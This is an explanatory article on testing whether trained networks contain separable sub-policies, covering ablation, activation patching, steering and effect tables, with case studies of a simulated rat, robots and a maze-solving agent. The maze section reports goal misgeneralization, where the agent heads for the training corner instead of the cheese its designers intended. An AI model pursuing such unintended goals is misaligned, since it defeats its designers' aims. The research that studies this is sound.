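# Isolating a sub-policy inside a trained neural network by perturbing one part of it

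## What it means to isolate a sub-policy by perturbation

A neural network is an arrangement of simple computing units. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and outputs a number called its activation. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward, while the activations vary with the input. When the network's output is an action, such as a torque on a robot's joint or a step to the left in a maze, the network carries out a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on what is observed. A language model also has a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word.

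Many policies are easy to describe in parts. A robot that crosses a room to reach a red door seems to do two jobs, choosing the door and moving its legs, and a different part of its network may do each one. If so, each part is a sub-policy, which is a part of a network that produces one identifiable piece of behaviour and can change without changing the others. Researchers often arrange such parts in levels. A level is a layer, a group of units or a recurrent state (activations that the network carries over from one moment to the next) that supposedly works above or below another, for example on goals rather than on movements. "Module" is a more cautious term for a set of units or weights that someone proposes as a functional part, whether or not it proves to be one.

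Ordinary training rewards results without requiring a network to use separate parts for separate behaviours. Whether a given network does so must be tested, and the usual experiment is to perturb one part, leave the rest unchanged, and see which behaviour changes.

### Why good behaviour cannot settle the question

Two robots could cross the room in the same way even if their networks work quite differently. One network might have a small group of units that represents the goal and a separate group that turns that goal into steps. The other might have in effect memorised the right joint torques for every view of the room, without representing a goal. In rooms like those they trained in, watching the robots wouldn't reveal this difference. Failures help a little more, but a robot that ends up at the wrong door may have had the wrong goal, or a weak left leg may have pulled it off course.

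In people too, a change in behaviour alone does not show which level changed. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, discusses the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to change the rule they use to sort cards. Some patients with frontal brain damage keep sorting by the old rule. Their errors suggest trouble switching rules, but Koch asks for separate measures of switching, simple associative learning and explicit knowledge of the rule before anyone names the level at fault.

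Inspecting a network's activations is not enough to isolate a sub-policy. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some variable, such as the robot's goal, from the activations. If it succeeds, the variable can be read there, but the rest of the network may not use it. Published work blurs this distinction fairly often. In a pilot study, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models. They judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the method had established, and they attributed this to unsettled vocabulary rather than bad experiments. Perturbation experiments are meant to prevent the pattern they describe, in which a correlation is reported with verbs that imply a cause.

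### The interventions

An intervention at run time changes activations but not weights, so the experimenter can undo it by running the network again without it. The target can be a single unit or a whole layer. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, it can also be the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that each layer reads from and adds to. Single units in such models often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers intervene on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the activations as a few active features out of a large set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, report that the set typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the original vector has dimensions. They also warn that small errors in the rewriting can add up and make the model behave differently than it would have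 on its own.

Removing a part's contribution is called ablation, and the crudest method is to set the part's activations to zero. But zero isn't inherently neutral in a trained network. If a unit's activation is usually around 5, the units after it have adapted to that value, and a zero is a strong and unfamiliar signal to them. The table of methods in *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining models that score other models' answers, marks zero ablation as out-of-distribution by construction, meaning that it always puts the network in a state outside its normal range. A behaviour that collapses after zeroing may have depended on the part, or the unfamiliar zero alone may have disrupted it.

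Clamping an activation to its average over many inputs is gentler. It keeps the part's constant contribution and removes only its variation, so a loss of behaviour points to the information the part was carrying. But the part may never output that average in normal running. For example, a unit that outputs +1 for "left" and −1 for "right" has a mean near 0. To avoid this problem, researchers also use replacement values recorded on other, randomly chosen inputs, which are realistic but noisy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and found that the effect varied substantially between replacements, so only the average effect was usable.

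If a network has a recurrent state, the experimenter can freeze it by holding it at an earlier value while the rest of the network keeps running. Freezing tests whether the behaviour needs the state to be updated, but not whether it needs the state at all, because the network can still use the old value. For example, a robot with a frozen goal may still walk well, but to a door that is no longer the right one.

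Activation patching replaces a part's activations with those recorded on another input or at another time. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If patching in a part's activations from "The Louvre is in" shifts the output towards "Paris", that part handles the landmark. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence instead finds parts that handle the language of the prompt. Ablation would disrupt both kinds of processing at once. Patching is more precise, but it can only reveal parts that deal with the difference between the two inputs. It misses parts that do the same thing for the Colosseum and the Louvre, however important they are.

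An experimenter can add varying amounts of random noise to a network's activations and measure how much is needed to disrupt the behaviour. The conclusion depends on the amount chosen. One well-known procedure adds noise to a language model's input to erase a fact, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that with slightly less noise than in the original setting, the model can still produce the right answer.

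These methods all remove or replace something, whereas steering adds to or transforms activations to produce a chosen behaviour. For example, it can add a multiple α of a fixed vector v, so that the activation h becomes h + αv. If refusals become more frequent as α grows, v can be used to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues conclude no more than that from such a result, because v may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the behaviour may arise through a mechanism that the model never uses without steering.

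### Necessity and sufficiency

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if supplying that part alone restores the behaviour. Ablation, freezing and noise test necessity, while steering tests whether a push to the activations is enough to produce the behaviour. Patching can test either necessity or sufficiency, depending on the direction of copying between a clean run, where the input produces the behaviour, and a corrupted run, where that input has been altered. Copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called noising, though it need not involve random noise, and it shows which activations the behaviour needs. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and it shows which activations are enough to restore the behaviour.

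Noising, which corrupts a component in a clean run, and denoising, which repairs one in a corrupted run, can identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with two toy circuits in which a component C depends on components A and B. In the first, C works only if A and B are both right. Corrupting any of the three breaks the output, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C, because repairing A or B alone leaves the other wrong. In the second circuit, C needs only one of A and B to be right. Repairing either one restores the output, so denoising finds all three components. Corrupting either one has no effect because the other is enough, so a researcher who ran only noising experiments would conclude that A and B did not matter.

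A robot needs both a suitable goal and a working gait to reach a door, so patching a good goal into a robot that cannot walk will not get it there. Scoring the goal and the gait separately is better than counting how often the robot reaches the door.

The position of the restored part in the network also affects the result. Activations copied from a late part of a clean run were computed from clean activations in earlier parts. If an experimenter restores an agent's lower level from a run in which the agent walked to the red door, the agent may well walk there again, because the copied activations carry the upper level's choice. The lower level is then sufficient for going to the red door, even though the upper level chose it.

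There is some disagreement about how far noising establishes necessity. Joshi and colleagues hold that necessity is a claim about what would have happened on one particular input, and that average effects over many prompts cannot support it. This is a fair objection to averages, but it has less force for a deterministic network. McGrath and colleagues observe that the experimenter knows the network's complete causal structure, down to individual parameters, and can intervene as often as desired, so the same input can be run again with the part removed. The rerun still leaves open which replacement value to use, whether another part could have done the job, and exactly what stayed fixed.

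### What stays fixed

"Holding the rest fixed" can mean three things: the weights stay fixed, which is true of every run-time intervention; the other activations keep their old values; or the experimenter doesn't change the other activations directly, but later ones can change in response. Zhang and colleagues define a causal effect as the change in output when one object takes a new value "while all other causal factors are held constant". Taken literally, this would freeze the later layers too, but in most ablation and patching experiments those layers recompute their activations.

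McGrath and colleagues separate the two cases in the notation of causal inference. Let Y be the output, u the input, Z the part under study with normal value z, and M all the other internal variables, which take the values m(u) in an undisturbed run. Write do(Z = z′) for forcing Z to a new value z′. Then

total effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′)) − Y(u | do(Z = z))

direct effect = Y(u | do(Z = z′, M = m(u))) − Y(u | do(Z = z)).

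The total effect of changing part Z includes the changes that spread through the rest of the network. The direct effect holds every other variable at its original value and counts only Z's own contribution to the output. Suppose Z adds 5 to the score of the right answer and a later part adds 3. The direct effect of removing Z is −5, however the later part responds. If the later part relied on Z and now adds only 1, the total effect is −7. If the later part compensates by adding 6, the total effect is only −2, and Z looks unimportant. Such compensation occurs in real language models, where it makes ablation understate what a part normally does.

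A related technique, path patching, lets a change reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching confuses. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and boosts or dampens its signal. Path patching can therefore test a supposed hierarchy by showing whether the upper level acts through the lower one or bypasses it.

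The vocabulary comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate. Robins and Greenland worked on it in 1992 and Pearl in 2001, and *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), by Jesse Vig and colleagues, brought it to language models. They changed the gender of a word in the input and measured how much of the resulting change in gender bias passed through one neuron or attention head, which they called the indirect effect, and how much bypassed it, which they called the direct effect. Their indirect effect of an input through a part is the same measurement as what McGrath and colleagues call the total effect of changing that part. In both, the experimenter keeps the old input, gives the part the value it would have had under the new input, and lets the rest of the network respond.

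Direct and indirect effects in a neural network do not necessarily add up to the total effect. According to *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022), Vig and colleagues' definitions guarantee this sum only for linear models, and neural networks are not linear. A researcher therefore cannot calculate one effect by subtracting the other from the total.

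### When the action changes the next observation

Agents add a difficulty that a network answering a single question does not have, because an agent's actions help determine what it observes next. Suppose an experimenter scrambles the robot's upper level and leaves the lower level alone. The scrambled and intact robots receive the same observation at the first step, but then they move differently. At the second step, the lower level therefore receives different observations as well as different commands. After a hundred steps, the two runs may have little in common.

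Perturbing one part of a network can appear to affect behavior that part doesn't control, because the perturbation changes what the robot does and therefore what it encounters next. A robot with a scrambled goal may wander onto loose gravel, where its gait gets worse, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the upper level controls gait. Conversely, a robot with a damaged gait may fall and see only floor. With no doors in view to choose between, it appears to have lost its ability to choose goals too. Holding all the later activations fixed does not prevent this, because the effect passes through the environment outside the network.

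Once a perturbation changes a network's actions, it also changes the observations that follow. Experimenters can limit this effect in several ways. They can compare only the first action after the perturbation, when both versions still share an observation, but a gait exists only over many steps. They can replay the observations from an intact run to the perturbed network, which keeps the inputs equal for as long as they like, but then the network's actions no longer affect what it sees. In a simulator, they can save many moments of an intact run, restart from each, and perturb for a short stretch. Where it is available, this seems the best compromise, together with scores that allow for the situation, such as scoring gait on flat ground only. Language models have the same feedback loop whenever they write more than one token, since each token becomes part of the next input. Experimenters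 often avoid it by scoring a single next token.

### The effect table

The results of such experiments fit into a table with a row for each perturbed part and a column for each behaviour. The entry for part i and behaviour j is

E(i, j) = score on behaviour j when the network is intact − score on behaviour j when part i is perturbed.

A large entry means that the behaviour suffered. In a clean separation the large entries of different rows stand in different columns.

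Two hypothetical networks, A and B, each have an upper and a lower level, and both score 90% on goal choice and 90% on gait before perturbation. In network A, perturbing the upper level lowers goal choice to 50% and gait to 88%, while perturbing the lower level lowers goal choice to 86% and gait to 30%. In network B, perturbing the upper level lowers goal choice to 50% and gait to 55%, while perturbing the lower level lowers goal choice to 60% and gait to 30%.

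| Invented network | Perturbed part | Effect on goal choice | Effect on gait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Upper level | 40 | 2 |
| A | Lower level | 4 | 60 |
| B | Upper level | 40 | 35 |
| B | Lower level | 30 | 60 |

Perturbation separates the levels of network A but not those of network B, even though perturbing each of B's levels does the most harm in the expected column. Perturbing B's upper level lowers gait by 35 points, so an experimenter can't change that level without changing the gait. B may still have a division of labour, however. Its perturbed upper level may be sending commands so unusual that an otherwise independent lower level can't handle them, or the robot may have strayed onto the gravel. A milder perturbation, a measurement of direct effects or a restart from saved moments could still separate the levels.

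Small entries in the table also need to be compared with chance variation. If each score in network A comes from 100 trials, the difference between 90% and 88% has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so neither the 2 nor the 4 in the table is distinguishable from zero.

A random control applies the same perturbation to a random part of equal size. Suppose the upper level of network A has 200 units. The experimenter picks 200 other units at random, perturbs them just as strongly, and repeats this with many draws. If the typical draw lowers each column by 3 points, the 40-point drop in goal choice is specific to the upper level. If the typical draw lowers goal choice by 38 points and gait by 3, goal choice is fragile and the table is not evidence of a module. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target,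 even well-designed measures can end up confirming structure no different from a random baseline. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, recommends patching unrelated states as a control. It counts evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, and the effect carries over to examples kept out of the search.

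For language models, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend much the same layout, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each measure. They prefer to measure the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, where logits are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. Probabilities distort the comparison, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The percentage of correct answers is worse for exploration, because it doesn't change until some threshold is crossed. The logit difference can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score and look like an improvement.

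### Lesions, rooms and a microprocessor

Neuropsychologists made tables of this kind long before anyone perturbed an artificial network. When damage to one area of the brain disrupts one ability and spares another, they call this a dissociation. A single dissociation is weak evidence that the abilities are separate, since the spared one may only have been easier. The evidence is stronger if damage to a different area disrupts the second ability and spares the first. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation for this pattern in 1955, and Network A shows it.

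*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the reason to expect such patterns. Many stable complex systems are what Simon calls nearly decomposable. As Koch restates it, interactions within a subset of the system are stronger or faster than interactions between subsets, which limits how quickly a local change spreads. In the long run each part does depend on the others, but only in an aggregate way. Simon's example, according to Psych Safety's summary of the paper, also titled *The Architecture of Complexity*, is heat flowing between the rooms and cubicles of an insulated building. When one cubicle warms, its neighbours in the same room soon warm too, while the next room responds late and only to the average. Separability in this sense is a matter of degree and depends on the timescale, so two levels that look independent ten steps after a perturbation may not look so after a thousand.

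*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the classic warning about lesions. It studies a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as a neuroscientist would study a brain, although engineers already know completely how the processor works. The behaviours studied were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed each of the 3510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of another 1560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two games, and some of these transistors were needed for only one game.

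In an effect table, each of those last transistors would look like a perfect module, with one large entry and two zeros. Jonas and Kording call the idea of a Donkey Kong transistor grossly misleading. The transistors implement simple functions, such as parts of an adder, which one game happens to need at start-up and another does not, so the finding would probably not carry over to a fourth game. The lesions were clean and the processor was deterministic and fully observable, but the columns were poorly chosen because each game combines many functions. Jonas and Kording suggest that the same lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation at every step. For an agent, this is a reason to use columns such as goal choice and gait rather than "maze 1" and "maze 2".

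## Motor controllers: a simulated rat and simulated robots

An experimenter can score separately whether a simulated animal makes a movement and whether the movement goes to the right place, which isn't possible with a microprocessor. In an early demonstration, *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a neural network to control a simulated rat, then silenced and stimulated its layers. They drew a more hopeful lesson from Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study, arguing that the failure of neuroscientists' methods on a chip is partly misleading because those methods were developed for brains that sense and act.

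### The rat and its network

The rat is simulated in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Merel and colleagues built its body from measurements of laboratory rats and gave it 38 controllable degrees of freedom, meaning the network can move it in 38 separate ways. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel colour image from a camera on the rat's head, along with body signals such as joint angles, acceleration and touch in the paws.

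One network learned four tasks. In the first three, the rat had to run along a corridor and jump over gaps, collect blue orbs in a maze, and climb out of a hilly bowl. In the fourth, called two-tap, it had to find an orb in an open field, touch it with a forepaw, and touch it again 800 milliseconds later, give or take 100. The network received no label for the current task, so it had to infer the task from the camera image. The rat runs and turns in several of these tasks, so researchers can compare the same movement across different goals.

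The top of the network is a recurrent core. It is an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer in which every unit stores a number called its cell state. The core passes its output down to the "policy layers", a stack of one, two or three more LSTMs depending on the version, and the last of these produces the action. Despite the name, the core is also part of the rat's policy. The policy layers also receive the body signals and the processed image by paths that bypass the core.

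Core units typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, while the policy layers were more active on timescales below a second. The rat gallops at four to five strides per second, so the policy layers changed fast enough to follow single strides, but the core mostly didn't. Core activity also differed sharply between tasks, whereas the policy layers showed similar activity for the same movement in different tasks. Merel and colleagues proposed that the core turns what the rat senses into a task-specific signal, which the policy layers turn into movements they reuse across tasks. This evidence came only from reading activations, so they tested the proposal by perturbing the network.

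### Silencing units in the two-tap task

In two networks trained from different random starting weights, the rat reached the orb with stereotyped movements, such as rearing up on its hind legs or jumping with a spin. Merel and colleagues ranked the units in each layer by how strongly their activity changed during these movements. They then silenced subsets of the high-ranking units by clamping them to their mean values between the first and second taps, and observed how the rat moved and how well it did the task.

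Clamping 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer disrupted the spinning jump. In the paper's example, the rat could not produce the jump at all. After core units that were active during the same movement were silenced, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb. Task success fell in both cases, and at several levels of silencing it fell less when core units were silenced. The appendix plots the success rates without printing their values, so the effect table describes the effects in words.

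| Silenced part | Effect on making the jump | Effect on aiming it | Effect on task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last policy layer, 64 units | Large: the jump breaks down | Cannot be scored without a jump | Larger loss |
| Core, units active during the jump | Small: the jump survives | Mild: some jumps miss the orb | Smaller loss |

The table shows at most a single dissociation. Silencing the core leaves the rat able to jump but impairs some of its aim. Silencing the policy layer doesn't show the reverse, because the rat can't jump and so its aim can't be tested. A milder perturbation of the policy layer might have shown it, for example if the rat still jumped clumsily but in the right direction. The missed jumps are also ambiguous, because a rat can miss by taking off with slightly too little force, which is a fault in the movement rather than the aim.

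The greater effect of damaging the policy layer is, by itself, weak evidence for a division of labour, because one would expect the same ordering in a network without one. The policy's last layer sits directly before the action, so any damage there affects the body immediately. Damage to the core must pass through the policy layers, which can still use their own inputs about the orb and the body. The kind of error is better evidence than the size of the drop in performance, since a fault in a goal signal should produce an intact jump in the wrong place.

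The clamp may also have disturbed the core less. A unit that drifts over several seconds stays close to its mean during a 0.8-second interval, so holding it there removes little. This cannot be the whole explanation, because core units peaked one after another between the two taps, and the experimenters chose the ones that varied most. Still, clamping equal numbers of units does not perturb two parts of a network equally when their units change at different speeds.

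Merel and colleagues describe no control with randomly chosen units, so silencing any 64 units of the layer might have done the same damage. The core condition partly addresses this, because silencing active units elsewhere did less damage.

### Replaying a recorded movement

In the complementary experiment, Merel and colleagues tried to cause a movement. They recorded a layer's activity each time the rat naturally performed a behaviour, averaged the recordings into a single trajectory over time, and wrote that trajectory into the layer's cell states while the rat was doing something else. During the two-tap task, for example, they made the rat perform spins that it normally used when searching the maze. This is activation patching with inserted values that change over time, as they did during the original behaviour.

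Replay worked more reliably in layers closer to the motor output. In the core, it rarely produced spins but occasionally produced dashes, which resembled the way many of the trained rats searched the maze.

The success near the output can easily be explained without a module. Overwriting the last layer's state almost dictates the motor commands, and the recording contains the results of every choice made earlier in the network. Replay in the core produced dashes instead. If the core held only a weaker copy of the movement, replay there should have produced weaker or rarer spins, whereas dashes that look like searching fit the idea that the core works on strategies. This is also the weakest part of the evidence, because the dashes were sporadic and the judgement that they looked like searching rests on watching the rat.

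The effect of replay also depended on the rat's posture and what it was doing at the time, as one would expect when the policy layer keeps receiving body signals. The averaged trajectory comes from moments when the rat was in a position to spin, so the same activity may do nothing useful when its weight is on the wrong feet. The layer's activity was therefore enough to produce a spin only when the rat's body was in a suitable state.

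### How much of the division was built in

Merel and colleagues trained the network with an actor-critic method, in which a network learns both which actions to take and a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training normally sends the errors in both backward through every layer that contributed to them and adjusts those layers' weights. Merel and colleagues blocked the action errors at the boundary between the policy layers and the core, so of the two, only the value errors shaped the core.

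Training therefore never adjusted the core's weights to make the rat move better. The core learned whatever helps predict reward, such as which task the rat is in and how close it is to the next orb, and these change slowly. The policy layers had to learn the movements because no other part of the network could. This arrangement would by itself produce something close to a division between slow task signals and fast motor signals.

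Merel and colleagues note that their description, in which the core represents value and the policy layers produce movement, is consistent with the training objectives. They count it as an advantage of artificial networks that the right answer is known in advance. On this reading, the experiment checks the method, because perturbation recovered a division that the designers had built in. It is less useful as evidence that networks develop such divisions on their own. The design did not guarantee the silencing result, though, because the policy layers could have ignored the core and relied on their direct inputs. The missed jumps suggest that they had learned to use it.

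The designers imposed less structure within the stack of policy layers, because one training signal shaped all of them. In networks with three policy layers, the first reflected slow features of behaviour more strongly and the last reflected fast ones, which Merel and colleagues call somewhat consistent with an emerging hierarchy. This finding again comes from reading activations. Researchers could test for a hierarchy by silencing each policy layer in turn and scoring the order of movements separately from their execution.

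The policy layer had the stronger effect on movement in both networks in the silencing experiment, but two networks are limited evidence. If only half of all training runs produced this pattern, two runs would both show it a quarter of the time.

### Later virtual rodents

The group's next simulated rat learned to imitate real rats. *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues, 2024) compared its network with neural recordings from living rats. According to the review *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), the network had learned an inverse dynamics model, which computes the forces needed for a desired movement, and its activity fitted recordings from motor cortex and striatum better than alternative models did. An *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a bug that had excluded many neurons. The fix raised the count from 1,249 to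 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in motor cortex, but didn't change the conclusions.

The match with brain activity is only a correlation, but Aldarondo and colleagues also perturbed the control network, according to another review, *The embodied brain* (2026). They perturbed its latent variables, a set of internal numbers between its input and its motor commands, and found support for the minimal intervention principle. On this principle, a good controller corrects only the deviations that would spoil the task. A rat reaching for an orb, for example, should control its forepaw tightly but can leave its tail alone. An effect table for such a controller therefore depends on what the body is doing at the moment of each perturbation, because the controller can absorb one perturbation and amplify another of equal size.

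*A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) criticises the 2019 simulated rat for often solving its tasks with movements unlike those of real rats, and the 2024 one for being able only to imitate. Its system, SCAMPER, starts from a network that copies recorded rat movements. Training compresses this network into an encoder, which turns a desired movement into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code and the current body signals into joint torques. The designers then freeze the decoder and supply codes from another source, such as random draws from a distribution that depends on the rat's current body state.

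They built two such distributions. The first, trained together with the encoder, mostly continued whatever the rat was already doing. The second, trained afterwards with the encoder frozen, also captured switches between behaviours. In 842 five-second runs at each noise level, the second always gave more varied behaviour, measured by the effective number of distinct behaviours. With enough noise, the first could match the variety of the real rats, but its movements became less realistic.

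The decoder was the same throughout, so the difference in repertoire came from the codes. This is a cleaner comparison than silencing half a layer, though here too the training created the split. It also suggests that the 2019 replays may have failed because the inserted activity suited a different body state, even if the lower level could still produce the movements.

Silencing can also be gradual. In the controller of *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026), groups of units correspond to cell types that biologists have identified experimentally, so the experimenter doesn't have to select units by their activity. The protocol multiplies a group's output by a factor k and lowers k from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, at a speed where the intact rat trots, with 30 trials for each of three trained networks. The resulting curve can show whether the gait degrades steadily as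 the group weakens or holds up until the group is nearly silent. Generic networks with the same interface and training algorithm serve as controls, to check whether the interface and algorithm alone explain the behaviour.

### Policy Dissection: driving single units

The rat's designers built levels into its network before training. Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, looked for usable parts in ordinary feedforward controllers, whose hidden layers have no assigned jobs. They modeled their approach on an experiment in which electrically stimulating different points of monkeys' motor cortex evoked different meaningful movements. They wanted a similar map for a trained network, showing which unit to drive to make the robot turn and which to make it speed up.

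The method first runs the trained controller for a few episodes (five in the experiments) and records every unit's activation alongside movement attributes such as speed, height and yaw rate (how fast the body turns left or right). It then converts each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how strongly each frequency is present in successive short time windows. For each unit and attribute, it adds up the differences between their spectrograms. The unit with the smallest average difference becomes the "motor primitive" for that attribute.

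The next step is to find out which way to push. Li and colleagues take the dominant frequency and measure the average phase difference p between the unit and the attribute, that is, how far one wave lags behind the other. From this they compute

ρ = 1 − |2p| / π

which is 1 when the two rise and fall together and −1 when they are exactly opposed. To drive the attribute, they overwrite the unit's output with a constant v = cρ for as long as the manoeuvre should last. The size c comes from trial and error, or from a feedback controller that adjusts it continually.

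Like a linear probe, the matching step finds only a correlation. A unit can have the same rhythm as the robot's speed whether it sets the speed or only tracks it through the sensors. In a walking robot, many units and joints share the frequency of the stride. Driving the unit separates these cases, because overwriting a unit that only tracks the speed should leave the speed unchanged.

Li and colleagues also followed two units through the training of a simulated car. One unit matched the car's speed more closely as the success rate rose, and the other matched the car's distance from the roadside more closely as the car left the road less often. They conclude that such units emerge during training. The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they chose the units for their close match at the end of training, and units chosen that way will tend to have matched less well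 earlier.

The effects of driving units are more convincing. Cassie, a two-legged robot trained in simulation only to move forward, could crouch, jump and flip backwards when a person drove the right units. For the back-flip, Li and colleagues drove the units for height, pitch and knee force together. They mention that the knees may then push unequally and make the robot roll, and that driving the roll unit as well can cancel this. In an effect table, the roll would appear as a large unintended effect. A person can therefore use these units to steer the robot, even though each unit may affect more than one movement.

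In the driving experiment, the car trained in light traffic and was then tested in 20 unfamiliar scenes with more cars, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A person could help either by taking over the steering and throttle or by pressing keys that controlled the matched units. In the table, PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm that trained the car's controller, and cost is the number of collisions.

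| Who drives | Steps with human input | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO controller alone | None | 3.37 | 75% |
| PPO controller, person takes over steering and throttle | 30.58 | 0.32 | 92% |
| PPO controller, person drives units | 2.55 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Person alone | 405.57 | 0.47 | 95% |

A controller trained with a different algorithm, SAC, also rose from 75% to 95% when a person activated its units, although there the direct takeover gave the lower cost. These scores measure the person and the network together, and the person decided when to swerve. The step count also makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because a unit can stay activated after the key press. Still, briefly perturbing a few units produced a usable manoeuvre while the rest of the network kept driving, which is part of what we would expect from a sub-policy.

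A four-legged robot gave a similar result. It had learned to walk over rough ground without sensing its surroundings, and in a field of obstacles it advanced 6.55 units of distance on average. When a person controlled the network units for yaw rate and speed, it advanced 16.94. A robot with vision, trained in the same field, reached 18.64.

In the comparison with a goal-conditioned controller, which receives its goal as an input, a feedback controller steers the robot instead of a person. Li and colleagues trained a goal-conditioned controller to turn the four-legged robot ANYmal on command. In one condition, a feedback controller steered the robot towards a target heading through the command input. In the other, they set the command to zero, found the yaw unit in the same network, and let a feedback controller set that unit's output. They plot the heading errors and describe the precision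 of the two as comparable.

This shows that the unit gives strong and fairly steady control over turning, even with the ordinary command at zero. The test was easier than it may appear, for two reasons. First, the network had trained with a turning command, so it needed some internal route from the command to the legs, and finding a unit on that route is unsurprising. Cassie had no such command for back-flips. Second, the feedback controller corrects errors as they arise, so even imprecise control through the unit can track a heading well as long as it pushes the robot in the right direction. Heading error alone cannot show whether driving the yaw unit changed only the robot's turning, but a record of its speed, height and roll during the test would.

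## A maze agent with two competing goals

Experimenters tried to separate what the simulated rat and robots did from how they moved. A different problem arises when an agent has learned two goals and can't pursue both. Its network may contain a sub-policy for each goal, or a single policy that responds to both. A well-studied example is a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards a piece of cheese.

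Langosco and colleagues trained this network, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. Each convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. The network has no memory. At each step it receives the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and in all 100,000 training mazes the cheese was within a 5-by-5 region in the top-right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned nearly the same reward. In new mazes, where the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes passes it and goes to the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in unfamiliar situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax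 Regret* (2025) reports that the maze follows a 2019 proposal by Hubinger for deliberately inducing this failure.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, first tested whether the mouse's choices are predictable. They used 5,239 runs in mazes where the path to the cheese forks off from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of runs, which is the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A regression on three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time. The most informative was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and without it accuracy fell to 75.9%. The other two were the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and dropping either one lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near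 the corner, even though reaching it always meant leaving the path to the corner.

### Finding the channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues looked for where the network represents the cheese's location about halfway through the network, after the first residual block of the second IMPALA block (a standard group of convolutional layers). The network has 128 channels there, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They moved the cheese around and found 11 channels whose positive activations moved with it.

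The channels could also carry other information, such as the position of walls. To test this, Mini and colleagues replaced the 11 channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not change the mouse's behavior, however different the walls are. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the mouse act as if the cheese had moved there.

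Across 200 mazes, patches with a different cheese position changed the most probable action at the fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% for patches with the same position. These channels therefore mainly contribute the cheese's position to the choice.

A control with 11 randomly chosen channels also supports this reading, but less strongly. For this control, Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities across all open squares in 30 mazes.

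| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese makes a clear difference only when the chosen channels are patched. But patching them changes behaviour more than patching random channels does, even when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suspect that the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on the action in general. The percentages are small partly because they are averages over whole mazes, including corridors where the mouse has little choice.

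Removing one of these channels has little effect. In a web post that preceded the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the same group describes setting channel 55 to zero in dozens of mazes. This slightly weakened cheese-seeking, and they saw no other change in behaviour. In an effect table, this would be a small entry in the right column. A small effect is to be expected if the other ten channels carry much the same information.

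### Moving the target with one activation

If channel 55 carries the cheese's location to later layers, an experimenter should be able to redirect the mouse by writing a false location into the channel. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, at the grid position where they wanted the mouse to go, and let the rest of the network run normally. In several example mazes the mouse went there instead of to the real cheese, but in others it ignored the edit.

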